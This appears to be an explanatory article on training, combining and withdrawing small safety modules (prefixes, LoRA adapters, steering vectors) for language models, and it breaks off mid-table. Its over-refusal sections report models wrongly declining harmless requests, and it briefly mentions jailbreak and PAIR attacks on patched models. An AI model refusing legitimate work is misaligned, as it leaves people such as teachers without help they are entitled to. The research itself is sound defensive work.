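# Composable safety patches for language models: training, combining, versioning and withdrawing safety modules

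## What a safety patch is and what combining patches demands

A safety patch is a small trained component that changes how a language model, called the base model, handles one kind of risk, such as abusive language or requests for help with a crime, without changing the model's own weights. The idea comes from software maintenance, where developers fix a fault found between major versions by shipping a small correction instead of the whole program. Researchers study how to train safety patches, whether several can run on the same base model at once, and what happens when an operator removes one.

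Suppose a company sells a seven-billion-parameter chat model that customers run on their own machines. Customers report that the model turns abusive when a prompt is hostile. The next version is five months off, so the company trains and releases a toxicity patch. Six weeks later, a recruitment firm shows that the model writes about nurses as women and engineers as men, so the company releases a bias patch to run alongside the first. Then teachers complain that the toxicity patch stops the model from discussing hate speech at all. The company now wants to withdraw that patch and keep the bias patch working. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same situation, with major releases only once or twice a year, and builds its patches as short learned prefixes.

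Waiting for a planned release is a poor alternative, since it may never come. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Companies already correct released models by cruder means. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and then restored the previous model, which took around 24 hours, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A year later GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company worked out why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the coding tool Codex and published a command for launching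 Codex without it, as *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts. A safety patch can also be removed, but its content is set by training.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model computes with numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the model's width. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has a width of 4,096, so a 20-token request becomes a table of 20 rows and 4,096 columns.

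The table passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position use information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of such models, explains that both parts take their input from one running set of vectors, the residual stream, and add their output back into it. The numbers in the stream are among the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

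After a request for bomb-making instructions, a safe model puts most of its probability on tokens that begin a refusal, while an unsafe model puts most of it on tokens that begin the instructions. A safety patch has to shift probability from the instructions to the refusal without shifting it for harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe.

### Three places to attach a module

A soft prefix is a block of learned vectors placed in front of the input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) puts a block P ahead of the embedded words X, so the model processes the longer table [P; X]. The vectors have the same width as word embeddings but need not match any word. They influence the answer because every later position can attend to them. A prefix of 50 vectors uses up 50 positions of the model's input.

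A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) changes the weights instead. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W₀ fixed and train two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

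up to a constant scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. The operator can keep B and A as a separate file or fold them into a single matrix W = W₀ + BA, which avoids any extra computing time. Subtracting BA recovers W₀. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, train adapters of this kind on refusals and describe them as plug-and-play safety patches.

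The remaining option leaves both input and weights alone and acts on the activations while the model runs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, one letter showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They averaged the difference in activations over the pairs to get a steering vector v, then added it at one layer:

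h̃ = h + m·v

The multiplier m sets the strength and sign of the added vector. With a vector for sycophancy at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and m = 2, the model praised a user's plan to eat only dessert; with m = −2, it warned about sugar and fat. Computing the vector takes only forward runs of the model, without gradient training. An operator can also delete the part of the activations that lies along a direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) argues that if a single direction governs a behaviour, adding that direction should induce the behaviour and deleting it should suppress the behaviour.

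All three modules are much smaller than the base model. A prefix of 50 vectors at width 4,096 has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters. A rank-r LoRA adapter on one d × k matrix has r × (d + k) parameters. For a square matrix of width 4,096, that is 8,192 parameters per unit of rank, compared with 16,777,216 entries in the matrix itself. The prefix is therefore as large as a rank-25 adapter on one such matrix. In practice, engineers adapt many matrices at once, so the total grows quickly.

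| Module on a model of width 4,096 | Parameters | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| LoRA, rank 1, one square matrix | 8,192 | 0.0001% |
| LoRA, rank 16, one square matrix | 131,072 | 0.002% |
| Soft prefix, 50 vectors | 204,800 | 0.003% |
| LoRA, rank 16, seven matrices in each of 32 layers | 39,976,960 | 0.6% |

The last row uses the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, whose layers each have four square attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. Its parameter count matches the 40.0 million that Arif and colleagues report for the rank-16 adapter they compare with their prefix.

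### How training shapes a patch

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. The trainer collects requests paired with good answers, which may come from people or from a safer model, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each successive token of the answer a higher probability. To train a patch, the trainer adjusts only the patch's parameters.

Imitation shows the model what to write and never what to avoid. Preference optimisation adds the contrast, by means of pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The usual older route fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

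L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Each ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. For a patch, the unpatched base model is a natural reference.

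Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v)/q(v) ), summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the two are identical. If a safe model assigns 90% probability to refusing and 10% to complying, and the base model assigns 50% to each, the divergence of the safe model from the base is 0.37 in natural-log units. Patch training can reduce the divergence between a safer model and the patched one, which pushes the patched model towards safer behaviour, or penalise divergence from the original model, which limits unintended damage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO includes the second kind of penalty through π₀, and a larger β penalises drift more strongly.

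### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard score for a patch against harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of those requests that get an unsafe answer. Another language model usually judges the answers, so the rate depends on both the judge and the choice of requests.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be reported together with the over-refusal rate (also called the false refusal rate), the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. Mou and colleagues retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on safe answers to harmful requests. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54 to 9. When the researchers read the answers of models trained this way, they found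 frequent refusals of benign instructions. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other because, according to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), harmful and harmless requests trigger refusal through partly shared internal representations.

### Four properties of a composable patch

The company needs four things from its toxicity patch (T) and gender-bias patch (G) for the base model (M).

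Each patch must work alone before it can be combined with others. M + T should produce less toxic text than M, while over-refusal and general ability stay close to M's levels.

Each patch must keep working when the other is installed. M + T + G should be about as free of toxicity as M + T and about as free of bias as M + G. Any shortfall is interference, for which researchers have devised formal metrics. This requirement is the demanding one because developers cannot test every combination. Ten patches allow 1,024 subsets, and a customer may run any of them. In the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had tested several changes to GPT-4o separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into flattery. Those were changes to training rather than detachable modules, but patches could fail in the same way.

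The order in which patches are combined should make no difference. This is true of adapters trained separately on the same base, because W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the same sum in either order. It isn't guaranteed for prefixes, because [P₁; P₂] and [P₂; P₁] are different inputs, and in most chat models the later block can attend to the earlier one but not the reverse. Training order also matters. If the company trains G while T is already attached, G adapts to T's presence, and training them in the opposite order would produce two different patches.

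Finally, removing a patch should undo all of its effects. Taking T out of M + T + G should give M + G, and taking both out should give M exactly. Detaching a prefix restores M. Subtracting an adapter does too, apart from rounding error, which the operator can avoid by keeping a clean copy of W₀. Removing only T is harder to do cleanly if G was trained with T in place, because nobody trained M + G, and its behaviour is unknown until someone measures it.

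### Where the software comparison breaks

Vendors can distribute and manage a safety patch much like a software patch. It is a small file that a vendor can number, sign, ship between releases, and tie to one version of the base model. Customers can install it without replacing the model, and the vendor can recall it.

The comparison with software breaks down when two patches are combined. A well-built code module declares what it accepts and returns, so other modules can use it without depending on its internals. Software patches do conflict, but version-control tools flag the most common case, two edits to the same lines. A transformer has no part of its residual stream reserved for toxicity or bias. Two adapters can interfere with each other even if they alter different matrices in different layers, because whatever the earlier layer adds to the stream becomes input to the later one. Even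 when two adapters modify the same matrix and their outputs add, the nonlinear steps that follow do not preserve the sum.

Two modules that each strengthen a behavior can have less effect together than one has alone. Panickssery and colleagues scored Llama 2 13B Chat by the average probability it gave to the refusing option in 50 multiple-choice questions. The plain model scored 0.78. A steering vector for refusal raised the score to 0.86, and a system prompt asking for refusals raised it to 0.95, but using both gave only 0.92. The gap and the test are both small, but the two effects clearly did not add. Combining a vector and a prompt did help with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, where the model scored 0.83 with the vector, 0.79 with the prompt and 0.93 with both. An engineer could not have predicted either result by examining the modules separately.

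Modules built for unrelated purposes can also interfere with each other. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points, but the self-awareness vector raised it from 4% to 42% in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Across all conditions, including simple jailbreak templates, the changes ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. The researchers also extracted the direction in activation space that best controls refusal and measured each vector's angle to it. Under one of the templates, that angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on attack success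 in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Among the Qwen models, larger ones were more sensitive, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones. These vectors were not safety patches, but prefixes and adapters also work through the same activations.

Keeping every module away from the refusal direction would only partly provide the missing interface. When Li and colleagues removed the component of their vectors that overlapped with that direction, the effect on attack success shrank. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* points out that refusal occupies more than one dimension, and nobody knows how many dimensions the region that weakens safety has. A vendor therefore cannot yet specify which part of the activations other modules must leave alone.

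## Training one patch and testing it alone

A vendor can train a patch by copying a safer model, such as its own next release or another vendor's model. Arif and colleagues call the released model M and the safer one M′, and they use M′ as a teacher. They fit a prefix P so that M with the prefix attached answers as M′ would. The prefix should minimise

E KL( π_M′(·|x) ‖ π_M(·|[P; x]) )

which is the divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the patched model's, averaged over representative prompts x.

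For a vendor that owns M′, shipping a patch has two advantages over shipping M′ itself. The patch for Llama-2-7B is a 4.71 MB file, while the model takes up 13 GB, and one teacher can serve many released models. The teacher can come from a different family than the model being patched. The patched Llama-2-7B still produced toxic text on 18% of test prompts with a Llama-2 teacher, 8% with an Aya-23 teacher and 5% with a Llama-3 teacher.

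### Fitting a prefix in two stages

Training begins with imitation. The teacher answers each prompt by taking its most probable token at every step, which gives an answer y*. The trainer then adjusts P to make that answer likely:

L_SFT(P) = −Σ log π_M( y*_t | [P; x], y*_<t )

The sum runs over all prompts and all positions t, and y*_<t is the part of the answer before position t. This loss replaces the teacher's full probabilities with its top choice, so the vendor needs only the teacher's text and can get it through an API.

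P starts as the word embeddings of a short instruction such as "Generate safe responses". Llama-2-7B produced no toxic text for 82% of prompts when training began from an instruction, compared with 34% when it began from random numbers.

DPO follows. The preferred answer y⁺ comes from M′ and the rejected answer y⁻ from M:

L_DPO(P) = −E log σ( β log [π_M(y⁺|[P; x]) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_M(y⁻|[P; x]) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

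The fixed reference π₀ is the unpatched M in the revised version of the paper. The original version used M′.

Arif and colleagues tried each stage without the other. Imitation alone produced fluent text but left toxicity close to the base model's level, and the patched model ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one only about half the time, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. High perplexity usually means broken or unnatural writing. Running imitation first and DPO second gave low toxicity with perplexity near the teacher's.

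The pairs for DPO need filtering, because M′ sometimes writes something unsafe and M sometimes behaves well. With a risk score S, the researchers keep a pair only if

|S(y⁻) − S(y⁺)| > τ_margin and S(y⁺) < τ_winner

The margin condition removes pairs whose answers differ little in safety, and the other condition removes pairs in which even the better answer is bad. For toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, the researchers drew 25 answers per prompt from each model and took the teacher's least toxic one. They set the margin threshold at 0.3 and the limit on the better answer's toxicity at 0.5. As written, the absolute value in the margin condition would also admit a pair in which the preferred answer is more toxic, such as one scoring 0.45 against 0.10 for the rejected answer. Anyone reusing the recipe should therefore drop the absolute value bars.

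A vendor would also have to try several values of the constant β. In theory a larger β holds the model closer to its reference, but in these experiments it seems to have moved the patched model further away. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, and raised perplexity from 10.8 to 13.2.

### Results for toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests

For toxicity, Arif and colleagues trained 50-vector prefixes on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw abusive continuations. They held back 120 prompts for testing and sampled five continuations of each. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, according to Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

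| Base model | Toxic rate, unpatched | Patched | Teacher | MMLU, unpatched | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Adding the instruction "Generate safe responses" to the start of the prompt as plain text left the toxic rate above 80% on all three models. The learned vectors, which are initialized from that sentence, therefore reduce toxicity far more than the sentence itself.

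The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In another run, with 25 continuations per prompt, the patched Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 12.5%. More continuations give a model more chances to write something toxic, so this rate should have been higher than the 18.3% measured with fewer continuations. Across the paper's experiments, the unpatched model's rate ranges from 55% to 100%.

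The gender-bias patches use 1,000 prompts about people in professional settings, and a teacher fine-tuned to avoid gendered language. The gender attribute score (GAS) is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word such as "she" or "his". The gender logits difference (GLD) looks at probabilities instead:

GLD = average of |P_f − P_m| / (P_f + P_m)

P_f and P_m are the total probabilities that the model gives to female and male words as the next token. On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut GAS from 0.29 to 0.01 and GLD from 0.67 to 0.47. On Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, GAS fell from 0.33 to zero, but GLD only fell from 0.45 to 0.43, while the model's teacher reached a GLD of 0.14. Vicuna-13B had stopped writing gendered words, but its next-token probabilities still favoured one gender almost as strongly as before.

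To test the patch on harmful requests, the researchers first fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmless instructions until the models complied with most harmful ones. They also fine-tuned separate copies on refusals to serve as teachers. They then gave each model 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used the classifier LlamaGuard-3 to judge the answers. On all three models, the attack success rate was 68% to 70% without the patch and zero with it. With zero successes in 320 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also weakened these models on purpose, and repairing them may be easier than improving a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

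### Training an adapter on refusals alone

Mou and colleagues train their patch in one stage, without a purpose-built teacher. They use about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safety training, and no general-purpose data. The prompts cover 15 types of attack, and each comes with a safe answer written by GPT-4. The dataset's makers screened these answers with a classifier and corrected them by hand where needed. Mou and colleagues freeze the model, attach a LoRA adapter and train it to imitate the safe answers. They use the same loss as in the prefix's imitation stage but adjust the matrices B and A.

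Developers usually mix ordinary questions and answers into safety training so that the model does not become less useful. The researchers tested whether an adapter needs this data by comparing it with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10.

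| Training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 | 7.43 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 | 6.06 |
| Full, refusals and general data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 | 7.10 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 | 7.31 |

The adapter's safety score was within half a point of the safest model's, and it lost about one point on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals severely lowered the MMLU score. Adding 12,000 general examples brought it back up but removed most of the safety gain.

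The MMLU score of 9 after full fine-tuning on refusals probably reflects refusals and wrong formats more than lost knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. But the test counts an answer only if it starts with the correct letter, so a model that refuses or ignores the format gets nothing even if it knows the answer. Full fine-tuning with DPO on safety data alone supports this interpretation, because it cut the same model's MMLU score to 11.83 but left its mathematics score unchanged at 45.8. Full fine-tuning on refusals did damage the model, though, since its mathematics score fell by 13 points.

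Llama-3.1 also gave the best results. The adapter reduced attack success from 40.05% to 7.80% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 56.70% to 7.15% on Mistral-7B and from 29.55% to 6.10% on Qwen2.5-14B. Mistral-7B lost 3.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 3.8 in mathematics. These losses are much smaller than those from full fine-tuning on refusals, but they are not negligible.

An adapter trained with DPO reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B only to 11.15%, compared with 0.45% for plain imitation. By contrast, imitation alone had achieved little for the toxicity prefix. The type of risk may explain the difference. Most refusals open with the same few words, so a model can learn them from examples. Non-toxic continuations can be almost anything, so the model has to learn what to avoid.

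Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested refusal-only adapters on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had been trained to reason at length before answering. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the original. On the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them.

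The same recipe failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where no amount of training gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the failure with a simplified linear model. If an adapter has Δ more ranks than the safety task needs, the damage to the model's existing ability is at most about

C · Δ / intdim(Θ)

where Θ is the matrix that encodes the ability, C is a constant, and intdim(Θ) is the sum of Θ's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Roughly, it counts the directions over which the ability is spread. Reasoning, they argue, is spread over many directions and can absorb a few surplus ranks, while following simple instructions is not. They did not measure this for the real models. All four of the models that Mou and colleagues patched were ordinary instruction-following models, and there the adapters worked. The 1.5-billion-parameter model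 may simply have been too small.

### Prefix and adapter compared

Arif and colleagues trained both kinds of patch on Llama-2-7B, using the same toxicity data and the same two stages. They measured toxicity by taking the highest score among each prompt's continuations and averaging these scores over all prompts. The average was 0.78 before patching.

| Patch | Parameters | Training time | Added running time | Final toxicity | Reduction |
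|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 2.14 hours | 24.0% | 0.21 | 73% |

The rank-1 adapter matched the prefix but used about 12 times as many parameters. The rank-16 adapter used another 37.5 million and lowered toxicity by a further 0.03. The table does not prove that adapters are the stronger form, because in a separate test, lengthening the prefix to 100 vectors reduced toxicity to about 0.14, well below the rank-16 adapter's score. The researchers did not tune the adapter in the same way, so the ranking could change again.

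The running times are for adapters kept separate from the model, which add multiplications at every adapted layer. Rank 1 adds nearly as much delay as rank 16, so most of the delay probably comes from the number of extra operations rather than their size. A vendor can avoid this delay entirely by merging the adapter into the weights. The prefix is then the slower patch, because its 50 vectors take up input positions on every request.

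Merging also has a drawback, as Hu and colleagues noted. A server often processes requests from several customers in one batch, and once an adapter is part of the weights, it applies to every request in the batch. This doesn't matter if a vendor has one patch for everyone, but if customers choose different patches, the vendor would have to keep the adapters separate and accept the delay, or use prefixes.

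### Acceptance checks for a single patch

Before a company releases its toxicity patch, it needs to check that the patch reduces toxicity, does not cause needless refusals, leaves the model's general ability intact, keeps its text readable and still works on prompts unlike those in training. Neither research team ran all five checks on every patch.

| Check | Arif and colleagues | Mou and colleagues |
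|---|---|---|
| Target risk | Yes, for all three risks | Yes, on three sets of harmful requests |
| Over-refusal | No | No score; they read some answers |
| General ability | MMLU, toxicity patches only | MMLU, mathematics and programming |
| Text quality | Perplexity for all; repetition for toxicity | MT-Bench |
| Unseen prompts or attacks | Toxicity and harmful requests, not bias | Yes, from fixed collections |

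**Target risk.** The scorer should be independent of the training data. Arif and colleagues used Perspective API both to select training pairs and to grade the finished toxicity patch, and they used LlamaGuard-3 in both roles for harmful requests. A patch can learn a classifier's errors along with its good judgements, and testing with the same classifier will not reveal those errors. A vendor should also score the patch with a different classifier or human readers. For toxicity, it will need a new scorer anyway, because Perspective API closes after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

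**Over-refusal** is the most serious gap. A prefix that made a model refuse every request would also have scored zero on HarmBench, and the harmful-request patches had no MMLU test that might have exposed it. Mou and colleagues have better indirect evidence, because a model that refused everything could not have kept its programming score. But programming exercises look nothing like harmful requests, and wrongful refusals are most likely to affect people who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as teachers who want to discuss hate speech. WildJailbreak's 2,210 prompts include harmless requests written to resemble attacks, so the team had suitable test material. The published attack rates are all multiples of 0.05%, which fits 2,000 scored prompts, and the remaining 210 are presumably the harmless ones.

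**General ability.** An average score can hide a larger loss in one subject. The toxicity patch for Aya-23-8B lowered the overall MMLU score by about five points, but the computer security score fell by 14 points, from 66% to 52%. That loss would matter to a customer who runs a security help desk. Llama-3-8B showed no such drop, so a vendor has to repeat the check for each base model.

A patch can improve a model's risk score by making its writing incoherent. When Arif and colleagues prepared to combine two patches on Llama-2-7B, they also tested the gender-bias patch for toxicity. It appeared to cut the toxic rate from 55% to zero, although nobody had trained it to reduce toxicity. Incoherent text is seldom abusive, so a toxicity score alone cannot show whether such a patch has made the writing civil or incoherent.

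Perplexity detects only some of these failures. With the bias patch attached, Vicuna-7B completed a sentence about a friend who likes the colour grey by calling the friend "very social and outgoing", keen to learn and fond of travel, and used almost the same words for a friend who likes collecting. Both answers are fluent and free of gendered pronouns, but neither is relevant to the prompt. Average perplexity had risen only from 6.8 to 7.4. Finding such failures requires someone to read the answers, or at least a test of whether they respond to the prompt.

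Perplexity is also hard to compare across different kinds of text. On the harmful requests, it rose from about 2 to about 9 when the patched models began to refuse, but this is little evidence of a change in quality because the models were writing refusals instead of instructions. The patched model and its teacher had identical perplexity to four decimal places on each of the three base models, although their sample refusals differ slightly in wording, so those figures deserve little weight.

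**Unseen prompts and attacks.** The toxicity patches also worked well on ATTAQ, a separate collection of hostile questions, where the rate of toxic responses fell from 84% to 6% for Llama-2-7B and from 81% to 18% for Llama-3-8B. Arif and colleagues also attacked the harmful-request patches with jailbreak templates from the internet, a simplified search for strings that break a model's defences, and PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. Across 100 sampled behaviours, these attacks always succeeded on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. However, PAIR had only five attempts per behaviour, fewer than a patient attacker would make.

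The adapters were also tested on jailbreaks from outside their training set, but these came from fixed collections. Mou and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the patched model as an open problem. This problem is pressing for a patch that customers install on their own machines, because an attacker can download the same file, test prompts against it without limit and compare its answers with the unpatched model's.

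## Combining patches that were trained separately

A vendor with finished patches for toxicity and gender bias can apply both to one model without further training. The model's resulting computation depends on the kind of module and how the vendor combines them.

### What each operation computes

The vendor can place two soft prefixes one after the other in front of the request X, so that the model processes [P₁; P₂; X]. This leaves the learned vectors unchanged, but two 50-vector prefixes take up 100 input positions. P₁ is also no longer directly in front of the request, as it was during training. The vendor can instead average the two prefixes position by position. The result, ½(P₁ + P₂), takes up only 50 positions, but it contains none of the learned vectors.

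Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. This sum equals a single adapter of rank r₁ + r₂, with B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ above A₂, so addition loses no information. Averaging the two updates halves both of them. A script that averages the factors instead of the products computes something different:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each patch shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the last two terms pair one patch's input matrix with the other's output matrix, although those matrices were not trained together.

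Two steering vectors can act at the same layer, changing its activations from h to h + m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, or at different layers, each with its own strength.

### Overlap between two rank-one adapters

The smallest adapters show how one patch can cancel another. A rank-one adapter consists of one column b and one row aᵀ, and it adds b(a·x) to the layer's output. The dot product a·x measures how well the input matches a, and b is the direction in which the output moves. Two such adapters together add

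(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ)x = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x)

If the input is x = (1, 0) and the first adapter has a₁ = (1, 0), the match is 1, so this adapter alone adds b₁. Suppose the second adapter moves the output the opposite way, with b₂ = −b₁. This might happen if the first patch teaches refusal and the second reduces over-refusal.

| a₂ | Match a₂·x | Sum of the updates | Average of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
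| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.4 b₁ | 0.2 b₁ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | b₁ | 0.5 b₁ |

The second adapter cancels 60% of the first when a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and none of it when a₂ = (0, 1), because it then has no effect on this input. Even in the latter case, averaging the adapters halves the first one. Averaging their factors would be worse, since ½(b₁ + b₂) is zero and this would remove both patches.

Two patches can still interfere on some inputs when a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. For x = (0.8, 0.6), the first adapter adds 0.8 b₁ and the second, with a₂ = (0, 1), subtracts 0.6 b₁, which leaves 0.2 b₁. Real requests can also match two patches. For example, a teacher's question about a slur against women concerns both toxicity and gender.

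The combined effect of two adapters also depends on their output directions, b₁ and b₂. If b₂ is perpendicular to b₁, the second adapter doesn't change the output along b₁, so the first keeps its full effect there. If b₂ equals b₁, the two adapters reinforce each other, and two refusal patches could make the model refuse too much. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adapters trained to leave other domains unchanged could simply be added together.

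This arithmetic holds for one layer, and later layers are not linear. Suppose a model refuses once some internal quantity passes 1. A harmful request brings the quantity to 0.5 and a patch adds 0.6, so the model refuses at 1.1. A second patch that cancels only 20% of the first leaves the quantity at 0.98, and the model complies. A stronger patch that adds 2.0 could lose 60% of its effect and the model would still refuse, at 1.3. An engineer therefore cannot predict how many refusals will be lost by looking only at the share that cancels in one layer.

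Earlier adapters also change the input to later ones, so the value of a₂·x computed from the unpatched model's activations will differ somewhat from its value when both patches run. Overlap scores can help a vendor decide which pairs of patches to test first, but they cannot replace the tests.

### Averaged, stacked and retrained prefixes

Arif and colleagues combined prefixes for toxicity and gender bias on Llama-2-7B. With the toxicity patch alone, the toxic rate was 43%. Averaging the two patches raised it to 100%, which eliminated the toxicity patch's benefit. The other two methods lost part of that benefit. The rate was 83% when they trained a second patch on top of the first, and 58% with sequential training, which continues training for the second risk after the first.

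An appendix to the paper extends the experiment to a third risk, harmful requests. In that extension, the unpatched model had a toxic rate of 100%, wrote gendered words in 66% of sentences, and gave safe answers to 10% of the harmful requests.

| Method on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate, two risks | Toxic rate, three risks | Gendered sentences, three risks | Safe answers to harmful requests, three risks |
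|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged patches | 100% | 99% | 56% | 8% |
| Stacked patches | 83% | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Sequential training | 58% | 85% | 18% | 94% |

The toxic rate is a strict measure with 25 continuations per prompt, but the average of each prompt's worst toxicity score followed a similar pattern. That average was 0.84 without a patch, 0.86 with averaged patches, 0.78 with stacked patches and 0.71 after sequential training.

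The averaged prefix was about as safe as no prefix. It scored 8% on harmful requests, compared with 10% without a prefix. Arif and colleagues describe this as worse than the baseline, but the difference is only about two answers out of 77. With the averaged prefix, the model's text was no less toxic but was less natural, as perplexity on the toxicity prompts rose from 10.0 to 13.2.

The way attention works may explain why averaging damages prefixes so badly. Attention computes a match score for each earlier position and exponentiates it to get a weight. A prefix vector whose score is 4.6 above another's therefore receives about 100 times as much weight. If averaging halves that difference to 2.3, the ratio falls to about 10. There is also no reason for the seventh vector of a toxicity prefix to serve the same function as the seventh vector of a bias prefix, so averaging mixes unrelated vectors.

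Stacking and sequential training both did very well on harmful requests, the last risk in the sequence, but lost most of their protection against toxicity, the first. The researchers tried to prevent this in the stacked version with replay, which mixes examples of earlier risks into later training. Replayed examples made up half of the examples in the imitation stage and a quarter in the preference stage, but the toxic rate still rose from 43% to 93%.

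### Prefixes placed end to end

The obvious way to combine two finished prefixes is to concatenate them. The paper's conclusion says that simple concatenation turns specialist patches into a multi-risk patch, but the main table in the revised version has no row for two independently trained prefixes combined this way. The appendix first describes the stacked patches as trained independently and joined when the model runs, but later as trained with the earlier patches frozen. The use of replay suggests that the second description is right, since a patch trained independently would have no earlier risks to replay. If the first is right, the toxic rate after concatenation was 93%.

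In the first version of the paper, Arif and colleagues tested concatenation by joining a 50-vector toxicity prefix and a 50-vector bias prefix with a separator token, in both orders. For comparison, they also trained a single 100-vector prefix on both risks.

| Prefix on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | GAS (gendered sentences) | GLD (gap in next-word probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 0.340 | 0.701 |
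| Toxicity | 0% | 0.304 | 0.362 |
| Bias | 0% | 0.008 | 0.486 |
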